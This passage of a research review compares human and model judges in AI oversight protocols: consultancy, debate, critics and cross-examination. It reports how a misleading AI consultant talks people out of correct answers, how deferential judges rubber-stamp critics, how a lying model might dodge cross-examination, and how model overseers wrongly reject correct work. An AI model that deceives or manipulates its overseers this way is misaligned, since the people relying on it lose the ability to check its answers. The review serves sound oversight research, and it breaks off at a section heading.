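Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people online, paid them roughly £10 to £20 an hour, and kept 507 judgments after exclusions. For the same project, they collected more than 75,000 judgments from language models. The cost of human judges explains why so many oversight experiments use small or older models instead. A model can also judge the same session under several sets of rules without remembering the arguments from one to the next, as a person would.

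To be a useful stand-in for a human judge, a model must change its answer in the same circumstances as a person would, though it can be less accurate. If a lying consultant can persuade people but not the model, the experiment will make a protocol look safer than it is. Researchers may also abandon a protocol that works if the model accepts arguments that people would reject.

Researchers often justify substituting model judges for human ones by reporting how often the two agree. Elasky and colleagues cite an earlier finding that strong model judges match human preferences more than 80% of the time, although these judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and their own answers. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises replacing human raters based on agreement figures alone. Such figures are easy to overrate, since two judges who are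 each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions will agree 58% of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$).

### People questioning Claude Opus 4.5

Carro and colleagues tested people and models as judges under the same two protocols, with Claude Opus 4.5 as consultant and debater. They asked about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, with ten narrower questions on each.

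On supersonic flight, for example, participants first said whether they believed that humans had built aircraft able to fly faster than sound. This sorted them into judges with a true starting belief and judges with a false one. They then chose between the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the claim that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, went through one three-round session, and answered again.

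The consultant could write up to 100 words per round and could not concede. It also had to argue from the matching general belief, so a consultant defending the research story had to claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up taking the same position in a debate and differ only in wording.

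People in the consultancy condition appear to have typed their own questions, since the protocol has the judge question the consultant and the sessions ran on a live chat platform. People in the debate condition read a finished transcript and asked no questions, so questioning cannot explain any advantage debate had here.

Among the 80 people who heard a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Among the 92 who read a debate, it rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). The final nine-point gap between the groups is weak evidence, because with samples this small a gap that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

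The single consultant's main effect was to talk people out of answers that were already right. In consultancy, 18 of the 41 people who started with the right answer abandoned it, compared with only 4 of 38 in debate. People corrected wrong answers at much closer rates, 16 of 39 in consultancy and 19 of 54 in debate.

It also made them more confident. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 in consultancy, compared with 58 to 68 in debate.

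### The same average from different judges

Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from 2025, judged sessions on the same topics. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy (p = 0.041) and from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, though the drop after debate was not quite statistically significant.

Claude lost nearly eight points in consultancy and people lost only two and a half, which makes Claude look like the more gullible judge. In fact it was much harder to move. It changed its answer in 15% of consultancies, while people changed theirs in 43%. Let $s$ be the share of judges who start out right, $h$ the share of right answers that judges abandon, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that they correct. Then

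$$\text{final accuracy} = s(1-h) + (1-s)\,c$$

Claude abandoned 14% of its right answers and corrected 23% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones. A judge that started at 51% accuracy and changed its answers at the same rates would have finished at about 56%.

Carro and colleagues wanted model judges to start out wrong as often as people did, so in another version they added a true or false general belief to Claude's instructions. Claude's average accuracy in consultancy then fell from 51.5% to 48.0%, almost exactly the human result. Judged by average accuracy alone, Claude would seem an excellent stand-in for human judges.

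| Judge | Starting belief | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | True | 60.4% → 58.3% | 61.7% → 70.2% |
| People | False | 37.5% → 34.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True (assigned) | 92.0% → 75.0% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False (assigned) | 11.0% → 21.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

In consultancy, Claude's accuracy fell 17 points when it started with a true belief and rose 10 points when it started with a false one, while accuracy barely changed in either group of people. In debate, people who started with a false belief improved the most, though they still did worse than chance, whereas Claude got worse when it started with a false belief. The human groups had only 32 to 48 members each, and no group's change in accuracy was statistically significant on its own, so the contrast between Claude and people is suggestive at best.

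An assigned belief may not work like a real one. The researchers told Claude to answer "authentically from this perspective" and ignore its general knowledge, but also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. They acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how Claude handled conflicting instructions rather than how it revises beliefs. Across the experiments, model judges' first answers to the specific questions also matched their general belief more often than people's did (87% versus 67%), though many of the people were probably guessing.

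Confidence moved in opposite directions too. Claude became less confident after consultancy, even in the group whose accuracy had improved.

Other models behaved differently from Claude and from each other. When Carro and colleagues gave them beliefs and showed them debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%, while GPT-5.2 gained only a point. Without an assigned belief, the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. It was right 68% of the time when the debater with the true answer spoke first and 27% when that debater spoke second. Only one model argues in consultancy, so a judge that favors the first speaker could make debate look worse than consultancy for reasons unrelated to the arguments.

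### Judges who had already made up their minds

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* sought judges with firm opinions about COVID-19. It surveyed 650 people and ended up with 68 judges. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The human judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, served as consultant and debater. It could cite a collection of web sources that included misinformation, so a consultant defending a false position had sources to quote. The judges did their own questioning, and had to type a response of at least 50 characters after each speech.

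Over 448 consultancies, accuracy slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. Over 448 debates, it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. The consultancy results depended heavily on whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer:

| Consultant's position | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
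| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Judges sided with the consultant in 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the right answer and in 63% where the consultant argued for a wrong one. They could tell the two cases apart to some extent, but half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a consultant argued against it.

In the researchers' own data, judges came to agree with the consultant in 133 of the 223 sessions where the two initially disagreed, although the researchers write that disagreement frequently made judges resist. This reduced accuracy because most judges started out right, so a consultant who disagreed with them was usually wrong (in 140 of the 223 sessions).

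After consultancy, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among judges with mainstream views and rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics. The mainstream group sided with wrong consultants in 71% of sessions and the sceptics in 53%. The difference in accuracy between the groups was not significant (p = 0.11) after the researchers allowed for each person having judged several claims, so these results don't establish that sceptics are harder to fool.

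Consultancy also weakened the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Scores worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy and improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate. After questioning a consultant, judges would have scored better by always saying 50%. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 2023 with human consultants and stories the judges could not see.

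Debate's ten-point lead in final accuracy is probably due in part to differences between the judges. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised. They started with about the same accuracy as the consultancy judges, so they weren't much better informed, but careful judges may gain more from any protocol.

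The first version of the paper tested climate claims only on model judges. The version presented at NeurIPS 2025 also tested them on human judges, and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two subjects.

### Models with human biographies

The researchers also tried to make the models more like the people they stood in for by giving GPT-4o the background of a real participant, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. GPT-4o then judged the same claims that people had judged.

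These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time in debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, while people scored 70.1%. The researchers see this as a promising sign for using such models as supervisors, but the personas fail as imitations of people. Although many of them held false beliefs about the pandemic, they were more accurate than both the people they were based on and GPT-4o with no persona.

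GPT-4o without a persona came much closer to human accuracy in debates, with 69.8% against 70% for people, but it agreed with the human judges on only 67.9% of them. If these figures describe the same sessions, GPT-4o and the human judge were both wrong in about 14% of cases. People were wrong in 30%, so the model repeated fewer than half of their mistakes, and an experimenter using it to learn which false arguments fool people would have missed most of them.

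Adding a persona raised agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7% in consultancy but made almost no difference in debate. GPT-4o was judging arguments written by GPT-4o, so it was no weaker than its consultant. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B was weaker than the consultant, and when it judged, debate beat consultancy by 19 points, nearly twice the margin with human judges.

### How far people defer, and what makes them defer less

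In both of these experiments, the consultant was wrong half the time by design. In the 2025 experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people knew that the model was usually right, which is closer to everyday use.

In the experiment where people questioned GPT-3.5, the researchers measured deference by asking them for probabilities before and after the conversation. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their odds on the answer roughly doubled even when the answer was wrong, and grew about four and a half times when it was right.

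Among the half of participants who had first read an argument for each answer, the odds on the model's answer grew about threefold, compared with fivefold for the other half. They also did better on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, and their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. People who usually defer to a model that is usually right will look well calibrated, so this last result might reverse with a less reliable model.

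The researchers told half of the participants that they could earn £6 if GPT-3.5 became substantially more accurate by imitating their way of asking questions, but this had no significant effect on how much people deferred. Nobody earned the bonus, though one participant came close. That person's long exchanges, used as examples, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on new questions from 75% to 84.9%, apparently by prompting the model to reconsider. Questions that help a model correct an honest mistake may not help much when the model is trying to mislead.

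In the second experiment, where people checked GPT-4's answers online, half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them verify its answer. This group moved as far towards wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards right ones. Experts reviewed the research questions for cases where GPT-4's answer was wrong, and thought that only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

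Even participants in a later wave, who earned $15 for each correct answer, were more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their research. According to Recchia and colleagues, when people found no contradicting information, they often treated that as support for the model. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

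Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as those who had seen them, but their scores were far more spread out. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and the worst two got 50% and 58%. The group is tiny, but the pattern fits the idea that seeing GPT-4's answers pulled everyone's scores towards GPT-4's score of 75%.

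### What a weak model's result can predict

The published figures from the science and COVID-19 experiments let us compare how often people and Claude abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones. The Claude results are from tests in which it was not assigned a belief.

| Judge | Protocol | Right at the start | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, science and technology | Consultancy | 51% | 44% | 41% |
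| People, science and technology | Debate | 41% | 11% | 35% |
| People, COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61% | 31% | 46% |
| People, COVID-19 | Debate | 63% | 15% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84% | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 10% | 18% |

In both human experiments, one consultant was about as good as two debaters at getting people to correct their mistakes, but the two protocols differed greatly in how many right answers people gave up. This difference barely appears in Claude's results. Someone who had tested only Claude would have concluded that the two protocols do roughly equal harm.

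Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that assigned consultancy didn't help model judges on questions without a hidden text, and neither of these later groups of people became more accurate after it. So if a protocol fails with several different models, that is a good reason to doubt that it will help people. Model results are a less reliable guide to how much a protocol will help. Khan and colleagues' human judges gained about three times as much from consultancy as GPT-4-Turbo did, even though neither the people nor the models knew the hidden stories beforehand.

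Model judges can also be too suspicious, whereas the people in the consultancy experiments were mostly too trusting. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check another model's work on 19 compliance tasks, alongside a record of the steps it claimed to have taken. More detailed records made some of the overseers reject correct work more often. When the evidence had no labels showing which option it belonged to, the overseers cited that problem in about 60% of these false alarms. Adding labels stopped the complaint, but the susceptible overseers still rejected correct work more often as the records got longer.

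Human and model judges differ especially in how their confidence relates to accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Claude judges with an assigned false belief tended to be less confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so the same filter would have removed many of their correct answers.

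Model judges can still be worth studying for their own sake. Some developers already train models on another model's verdicts, and for them Claude's losses are direct evidence about a possible overseer. If the overseer will be a person, Kim's proposal makes more sense than replacing human judges entirely. Under that proposal, a model judges every case and people judge a sample, with more human judgments where the model predicts them poorly. For consultancy, much of the human judging would then go to sessions where the judge starts out right and the consultant is wrong.

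## Does the benefit come from the judge's questions or from a second source?

In the science experiment by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading a debate without asking any questions, but not after questioning a lone consultant. This seems to favour a second source over questions, but the debates also contained replies to the other side's claims, and their judges were not the people who questioned the consultant.

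Comparisons like this one don't separate the effects of the judge's questions, extra speeches from the same model, and a second model's assessment of the answer. To isolate the effect of the questions, researchers could keep the consultant, the answer it defends and the number of words it writes the same, and vary only what happens between speeches. Some judges would ask questions, while others would let the consultant continue without asking any. A third group would read sessions containing another judge's questions, which would show whether questions help more when they address the judge's own doubts.

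Researchers could also compare the judges who ask nothing with judges who read only the first speech, which would help isolate the effect of the extra speeches. To isolate the effect of the second source, they could keep the total amount of text the same but have another model, which has reached its own verdict, write half of it.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If questions raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, researchers would need about 1,250 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Michael and colleagues ran 96 human consultancies. A smaller study that finds no significant effect can rule out a large benefit from questions but not a modest one.

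### Letting the judge ask

Khan and colleagues tested ordinary debate and interactive debate, in which the judge can question the debaters between rounds. Human and model judges both did better with either kind of debate than with consultancy or when answering unaided.

Letting the judge ask questions seems to have added little to debate. In a pilot with Qwen3.5-122B, Elasky and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on accuracy, which they describe as consistent with Khan and colleagues' results. They left questions out of their main experiments. They report the pilot in one sentence without figures, so it is weak evidence against a small benefit.

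Judges' questions may be valuable with a lone consultant even if they clearly don't help in debate, where an opponent already has a reason to raise the points the judge would ask about. In the dispute over the spy story *The Cool War*, the opposing debater quoted the planted invoice unprompted, while the judge of a lone consultant never got the consultant to reveal it.

The judge's questions could do more harm without an opposing debater. In a debate, the opponent can correct a misleading reply in the next round, but when a lone consultant gives a reply like that, it stands unless the judge notices that it is misleading.

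The closest tests with a single consultant do not settle whether the benefit comes from the judge's questions or from a second source. Kenton and colleagues cut consultancy from three rounds to one and found no significant change in accuracy, but this removed both the questions and the later speeches. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges did about as well with GPT-4-Turbo's questions as with their own, but the consultant answered questions in both cases.

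### A critic that is free to agree

The second source is easier to study, and Elasky and colleagues' May 2026 experiments isolate it fairly well. A stronger model writes a solution, and a weaker judge must decide whether it is right. In open consultancy, the stronger model defends its solution in two speeches. In debate, a critic reads the solution and decides whether it agrees, then both sides write two speeches. Each protocol starts from the same solution, and the judge never asks questions.

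The critic does not have to oppose the solution, unlike the debaters in most earlier experiments. It is the same model that wrote the solution, so it has no additional information or skill. But its task is to check an answer instead of producing and defending one.

The team tested three pairs of models on 976 competitive programming problems, where a solution had to pass hidden tests to count as correct, and two more pairs on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require a model to work out a visual rule from examples and produce exactly the right grid. The capability gap was widest on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

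Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1. The F1 score measures how well a judge identifies one kind of solution:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

The team calculated F1 separately for wrong and right solutions, then averaged the two to get macro-F1. In the F1 for wrong solutions, a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right one that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong one that it accepts. If 60.8% of solutions are right and the judge accepts every solution, its accuracy is 60.8%. But its F1 is 0.756 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

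In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three model pairs on mathematics problems and published the macro-F1 scores together. Each row below lists the stronger model first and the judge second.

| Task and models | Solution only | Solution and defence (open consultancy) | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
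| Logic: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
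| Maths: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs. A simpler judge prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair on code from 14 points to 7, so the paper gives the range as 7 to 16. Of the other two pairs, one gained about one point and the other gained nothing, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to three to five points for them.

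A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to the metric because macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly divided. If half the solutions are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them but only about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. Consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, so it could score worse than the other protocol even if both were useless.

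Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what random judges would score if they accepted solutions as often as the real judges did. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the random judges' scores differed by only about one point between the two protocols. The gains also held on balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. Random guessing cannot raise this average above 50%, however often the judge accepts solutions. Debate improved it by 13 to 14 points for the three pairs, compared with 8 to 11 points for plain accuracy.

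The same researcher thought the protocol was closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to debate, and argued that oversight research should test models with opposing incentives. But the lack of opposing incentives helps isolate the effect of a second opinion, because neither model has been told to defend something it thinks is false. The protocol doesn't show how a critic would behave if its reward depended on beating the first model.

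### More speeches from the same model

The judge sees the same solution in the first two columns of scores, but in the second it also reads the stronger model's two speeches defending that solution, so comparing the columns shows the effect of the extra talk. On code and logic, the defence changed macro-F1 by between −1 and +5 points. On mathematics, it lowered the score for all three pairs, by 7 to 11 points. When Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts of the less capable models, they found that a full defence led judges into false agreement much more often than the solution alone did.

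The judges asked no questions in these sessions, so the losses come from one-sided advocacy itself. Questions might have reduced the losses or prompted more advocacy.

Extra speeches did little in debate either. Full debate scored within two points of the critic's opening alone for seven of the eight pairs, and five points worse for the eighth. In the three pairs that gained on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict in both versions 94% to 99% of the time. The critic's first message therefore accounts for almost all of the benefit. The team estimated that, with the Opus models, judging a puzzle cost $0.76 with the critic's opening and $1.48 with a one-sided defence.

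These figures concern verdicts on solutions from models with no training in the protocol. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals could still help in training, for example by giving models more varied material to learn from.

The defence can make the judge perform worse, so open consultancy is sometimes too easy a baseline. On mathematics, debate beat consultancy by about six points for the gpt-oss pair, which the team counts as a success for debate. But the judge did as well when it read only the solution as it did with debate. For the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points on mathematics but beat the solution alone by only 4.9, so about two-thirds of debate's apparent advantage over consultancy came from avoiding the harm done by the defence.

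The three successes on code and logic are more convincing, since debate also beat the solution alone by 15 to 19 points there.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues argue that for a critic to help, it must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Their published counts show the first condition clearly. The next table gives plain accuracy for the original five pairs. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the program or testing a new case, when it reached a correct verdict.

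| Models | Judge with solution only | Critic | Judge after debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 92% | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 83% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 78% | 67% | 53% |

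In the first three pairs, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the unaided judge, and the judge's accuracy rose to about the critic's level. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was less accurate than the judge, so it could give the judge little help. In the smaller Qwen pair, the two were nearly equal in accuracy.

In all five pairs, models were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of problems but classified solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time. This doesn't explain why debate helped some pairs, because it was also true of the two pairs that debate did not help. To be useful, a critic has to check solutions more accurately than the judge does.

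One programming problem shows how a critic can help a judge. The program had to build a tree of $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The lowest possible total is $2n-1$, but the program rejected only totals below $n$. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the program alone, it worked through the samples in the problem statement and one trivial case, then approved it. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct lower bound. The judge derived the bound again, then found the bug with a three-node test that neither side had tried.

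The gpt-oss judge missed a similar chance to catch a bug. The critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge wrongly claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for zero, then approved the program with 99% confidence.

This judge checked for itself in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw just the solution, but in only 16% when it had only the critic's opening to read. For the smaller Qwen judge, the share fell from 61% to 25%. A second source can therefore make a weak judge do less of its own checking.

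The evidence is weaker for the second condition than for the first. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so these experiments cannot show whether checking matters once the critic is better than the judge. Claude Opus assigned the labels for checking, and no human reviewed even a sample.

The judges that appeared to check may also have deferred more than the labels suggest. In their June update, Elasky and colleagues report the judge's recall, the share of cases in a class that it identifies correctly. For the larger Qwen pair, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some drop is expected, because problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. The team still concludes that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic in many cases, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

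If the judges simply deferred to the critics, that would explain why the judges' final accuracy was so close to the critics'. It would also mean that the benefit came mainly from replacing the judge's opinion with a better one. That works as long as the critic is honest, but a dishonest critic could mislead a deferential overseer just as a dishonest consultant could.

The critics in these experiments erred mostly by approving wrong solutions. They invented objections in about 1% to 2% of the logic puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming problems. In one programming session, a critic left out a step while tracing correct code and concluded that the program failed an example. When the other model pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace.

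### A stronger judge needs the critic less

Elasky and colleagues also gave the finished programming transcripts from the larger Qwen pair to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that had written them. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate, so debate's lead shrank from 14 points to about 3.

The judge's instructions also affected the results. The original prompt told the judge to treat the defence as biased and to work through an example of its own before deciding. When the researchers removed these and two other instructions, the smaller judge improved by 8 points in consultancy and by about one in debate. They think the sceptical wording had pushed it towards rejecting correct solutions. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, debate beat consultancy by only two points, which was not statistically significant (p =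 0.12).

About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that suited debate better than consultancy. However, the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because that judge then returned more verdicts in an unreadable format.

A judge that can already assess the solution gains little from a critic, and it could likewise have less need to question a consultant.

Each pair of models also came from a single family. A commenter pointed out that a critic from the judge's own family might be easier for the judge to understand but might miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought the second effect was more likely. If so, a critic from another developer might find faults that these critics missed.

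### Why a second consultant did not replace the critic

A critic gives the judge a second opinion, but also adds more text and uses more computing power. Elasky and colleagues tested whether the extra computing alone could explain the gain by running preliminary experiments with double consultancy on the programming problems. Two consultants each wrote and defended a solution without seeing the other's work, and the judge ruled on both.

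For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 was 0.695 with one consultant and 0.717 with two, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). For the smaller pair, macro-F1 fell from 0.694 with one consultant to 0.638 with two (p = 0.003). The critic had raised the larger pair's score to 0.833, so having two speakers instead of one does not explain the critic's effect.

This seems to conflict with Arnesen and colleagues' finding that double consultancy produced most of debate's advantage. But their two consultants defended opposite answers about a hidden story, so good evidence for one answer counted against the other, and the second consultant could quote passages the first left out.

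The second consultant in Elasky and colleagues' study defended a separate program. Both programs could be right or both wrong, so the second consultant didn't have to address the first program's faults. The judge could already see the whole problem. In this setting, a second source helps by examining the answer that the judge has to assess.

Earlier work by Elasky and Nakasako, published in February 2026, shows that flawed tasks can distort measurements of that help. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions with debate, against 30% when it read only the solution. The team later traced much of this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and flagged quality problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

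In one task, a program had to produce a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the correct answer according to the test was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge was marked wrong for approving them. Faulty tasks like this one are a plausible explanation for the result, but the team's later successes come from other sets of problems, so they do not show that repairing these tasks would have reversed it.

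### People who hear the other case

The experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes closer than most to isolating the effect of a second argument on human judges. All the judges could question GPT-3.5, but the half who had first read an argument for each answer did better on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong. The researchers compare this condition to double consultancy.

People in that experiment had read an argument for the alternative before they started asking questions, but no independent critic had examined GPT-3.5's answer. That argument may have given them something specific to ask about, or made the model's answer seem less certain. The experiment had no group that read the two arguments without asking questions, so it cannot show whether the arguments worked by improving the questions.

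In the COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges could respond in both debate and consultancy. The second speaker therefore explains debate's lead there better than the judge's ability to ask questions does. However, the debate judges were also more careful and more practised, which may account for some of the lead.

A second source can also fail to help the judge decide. Michael and colleagues warn that on some questions, each debater's best strategy may be an argument too complex for the judge to follow. The judge would then know that the debaters disagree but be unable to tell which one is right.

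## Can cross-examination expose a false claim through contradictions?

Often a judge has no critic and must cross-examine the model that gave the answer, looking for replies that contradict its claim. If a model says that Wanlockhead, a village in Scotland, is in France, it should also name a French city when the judge asks for one nearby. If it names Edinburgh instead, the judge can reject the claim without having heard of Wanlockhead.

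How well cross-examination works depends on why the claim is false. A model that has made an honest mistake can't deliberately avoid replies that would expose it, so it may contradict itself when the judge asks about the subject in a different way. A model that is lying can choose replies that fit the lie, or stay vague. But lying well takes skill that GPT-4 lacked in the 2023 consultancies, where it sometimes revealed the right answer when a judge asked for a summary.

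### One language model examines another

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) turned cross-examination into a procedure that language models can run by themselves. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, and another, the examiner, decides whether it is true.

1. The examinee answers a factual question in the form of a claim.
2. The examiner reads the claim and writes its first questions, which the examinee answers.
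3. The examiner reads the replies and states whether it has follow-up questions. If it does, the examinee answers those too. This repeats until the examiner has no more questions or the examination reaches five turns.
4. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

In one examination, ChatGPT claimed that the Irish songwriter Ben Findon wrote the song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". A second copy of ChatGPT asked five questions, including who the credited songwriters were and what nationality Findon was. The examinee replied that three people had written the song and that Findon was British. After asking for further sources, the examiner rejected the claim because Findon was only a co-writer. Its verdict didn't mention the contradiction about his nationality.

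### How many false claims it caught

Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of four sets: LAMA (fill-in-the-blank facts), TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (questions from real users) and PopQA (facts rewritten as questions). They measured precision, the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. The table gives precision, then recall, in per cent, for ChatGPT examining its own claims.

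| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking "are you sure?" | 82.3 / 25.2 | 79.9 / 17.9 | 85.2 / 29.1 | 78.4 / 35.7 |
| Letting the model answer "I don't know" | 49.1 / 52.4 | 48.7 / 66.5 | 62.5 / 60.7 | 70.0 / 61.1 |
| One cross-examination | 85.1 / 70.7 | 82.8 / 71.6 | 74.5 / 74.9 | 83.6 / 77.1 |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 86.6 / 75.8 | 84.5 / 80.8 | 82.3 / 76.1 | 87.0 / 84.0 |

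When asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT reaffirmed most of its false claims. Cross-examination caught two to four times as many false claims as that question did. With GPT-3, the researchers could also use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Rejecting low-probability answers caught 78% of false claims, averaged over the four sets, compared with 68% for a single cross-examination, but it also rejected many more true claims.

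We can also work out how much it means when a claim passes. Let $t$ be the share of true claims that pass and $f$ the share of false ones. Then

$$\text{odds of truth after passing} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

Passing cross-examination was useful evidence that a claim was true. On PopQA, 82% of ChatGPT's true claims passed and 23% of its false ones did, so passing multiplied the odds that a claim was true by about 3.6. Overall, 46% of the claims were true, compared with 75% of those that passed, so a quarter of the claims that passed were still false. On LAMA, passing multiplied the odds by about 3.3, and the share of true claims rose from 81% overall to 93% among those that passed.

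Some of the rejections may have had little to do with contradictions. ChatGPT gave no clear verdict on about 15% of its own claims, averaged over the four sets. The published figures imply that it rejected about 32% in total, so nearly half of its rejections may have come from failing to reach a verdict.

The follow-up questions also contributed less than Cohen and colleagues suggest. On Natural Questions, a single examination of GPT-3 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 68.5 with follow-up questions and 68.3 without them. Cohen and colleagues report a drop from 78.0 to 68.3, but 78.0 is the score for the majority of three examinations. Follow-up questions helped GPT-3 most on PopQA, where they added about four points.

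### Why this did not test a weak judge

In two of the three pairings, the examiner and the examinee were the same model. In the third, ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, which had answered fewer questions correctly than ChatGPT on every question set. The examiner was therefore never weaker than the examinee, and it could reject a claim without finding a contradiction if it could already answer the question correctly.

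The researchers needed an examiner that gave its verdict without asking questions to rule this out, but they did not include one. They acknowledge that further analysis is needed to show whether the examiner used the replies. They also tried LLaMA-7B as examiner, but report only that it "did not work well", possibly because it was worse at following instructions. Small models have become much better at following instructions since 2023, so this failure is weak evidence about what a weak judge could do now.

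In a further test, the researchers told the models to answer questions wrongly, then cross-examined them. ChatGPT rejected between 84% and 98% of these false claims, compared with 71% to 77% of its ordinary mistakes. The gap may not mean that lies are easier to catch than errors, because the published prompts include no instruction for the examinee to keep up the lie under questioning. Some of the claims were also absurd, such as one that placed Fontenay in Antarctica.

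### Asking a good question and noticing the contradiction

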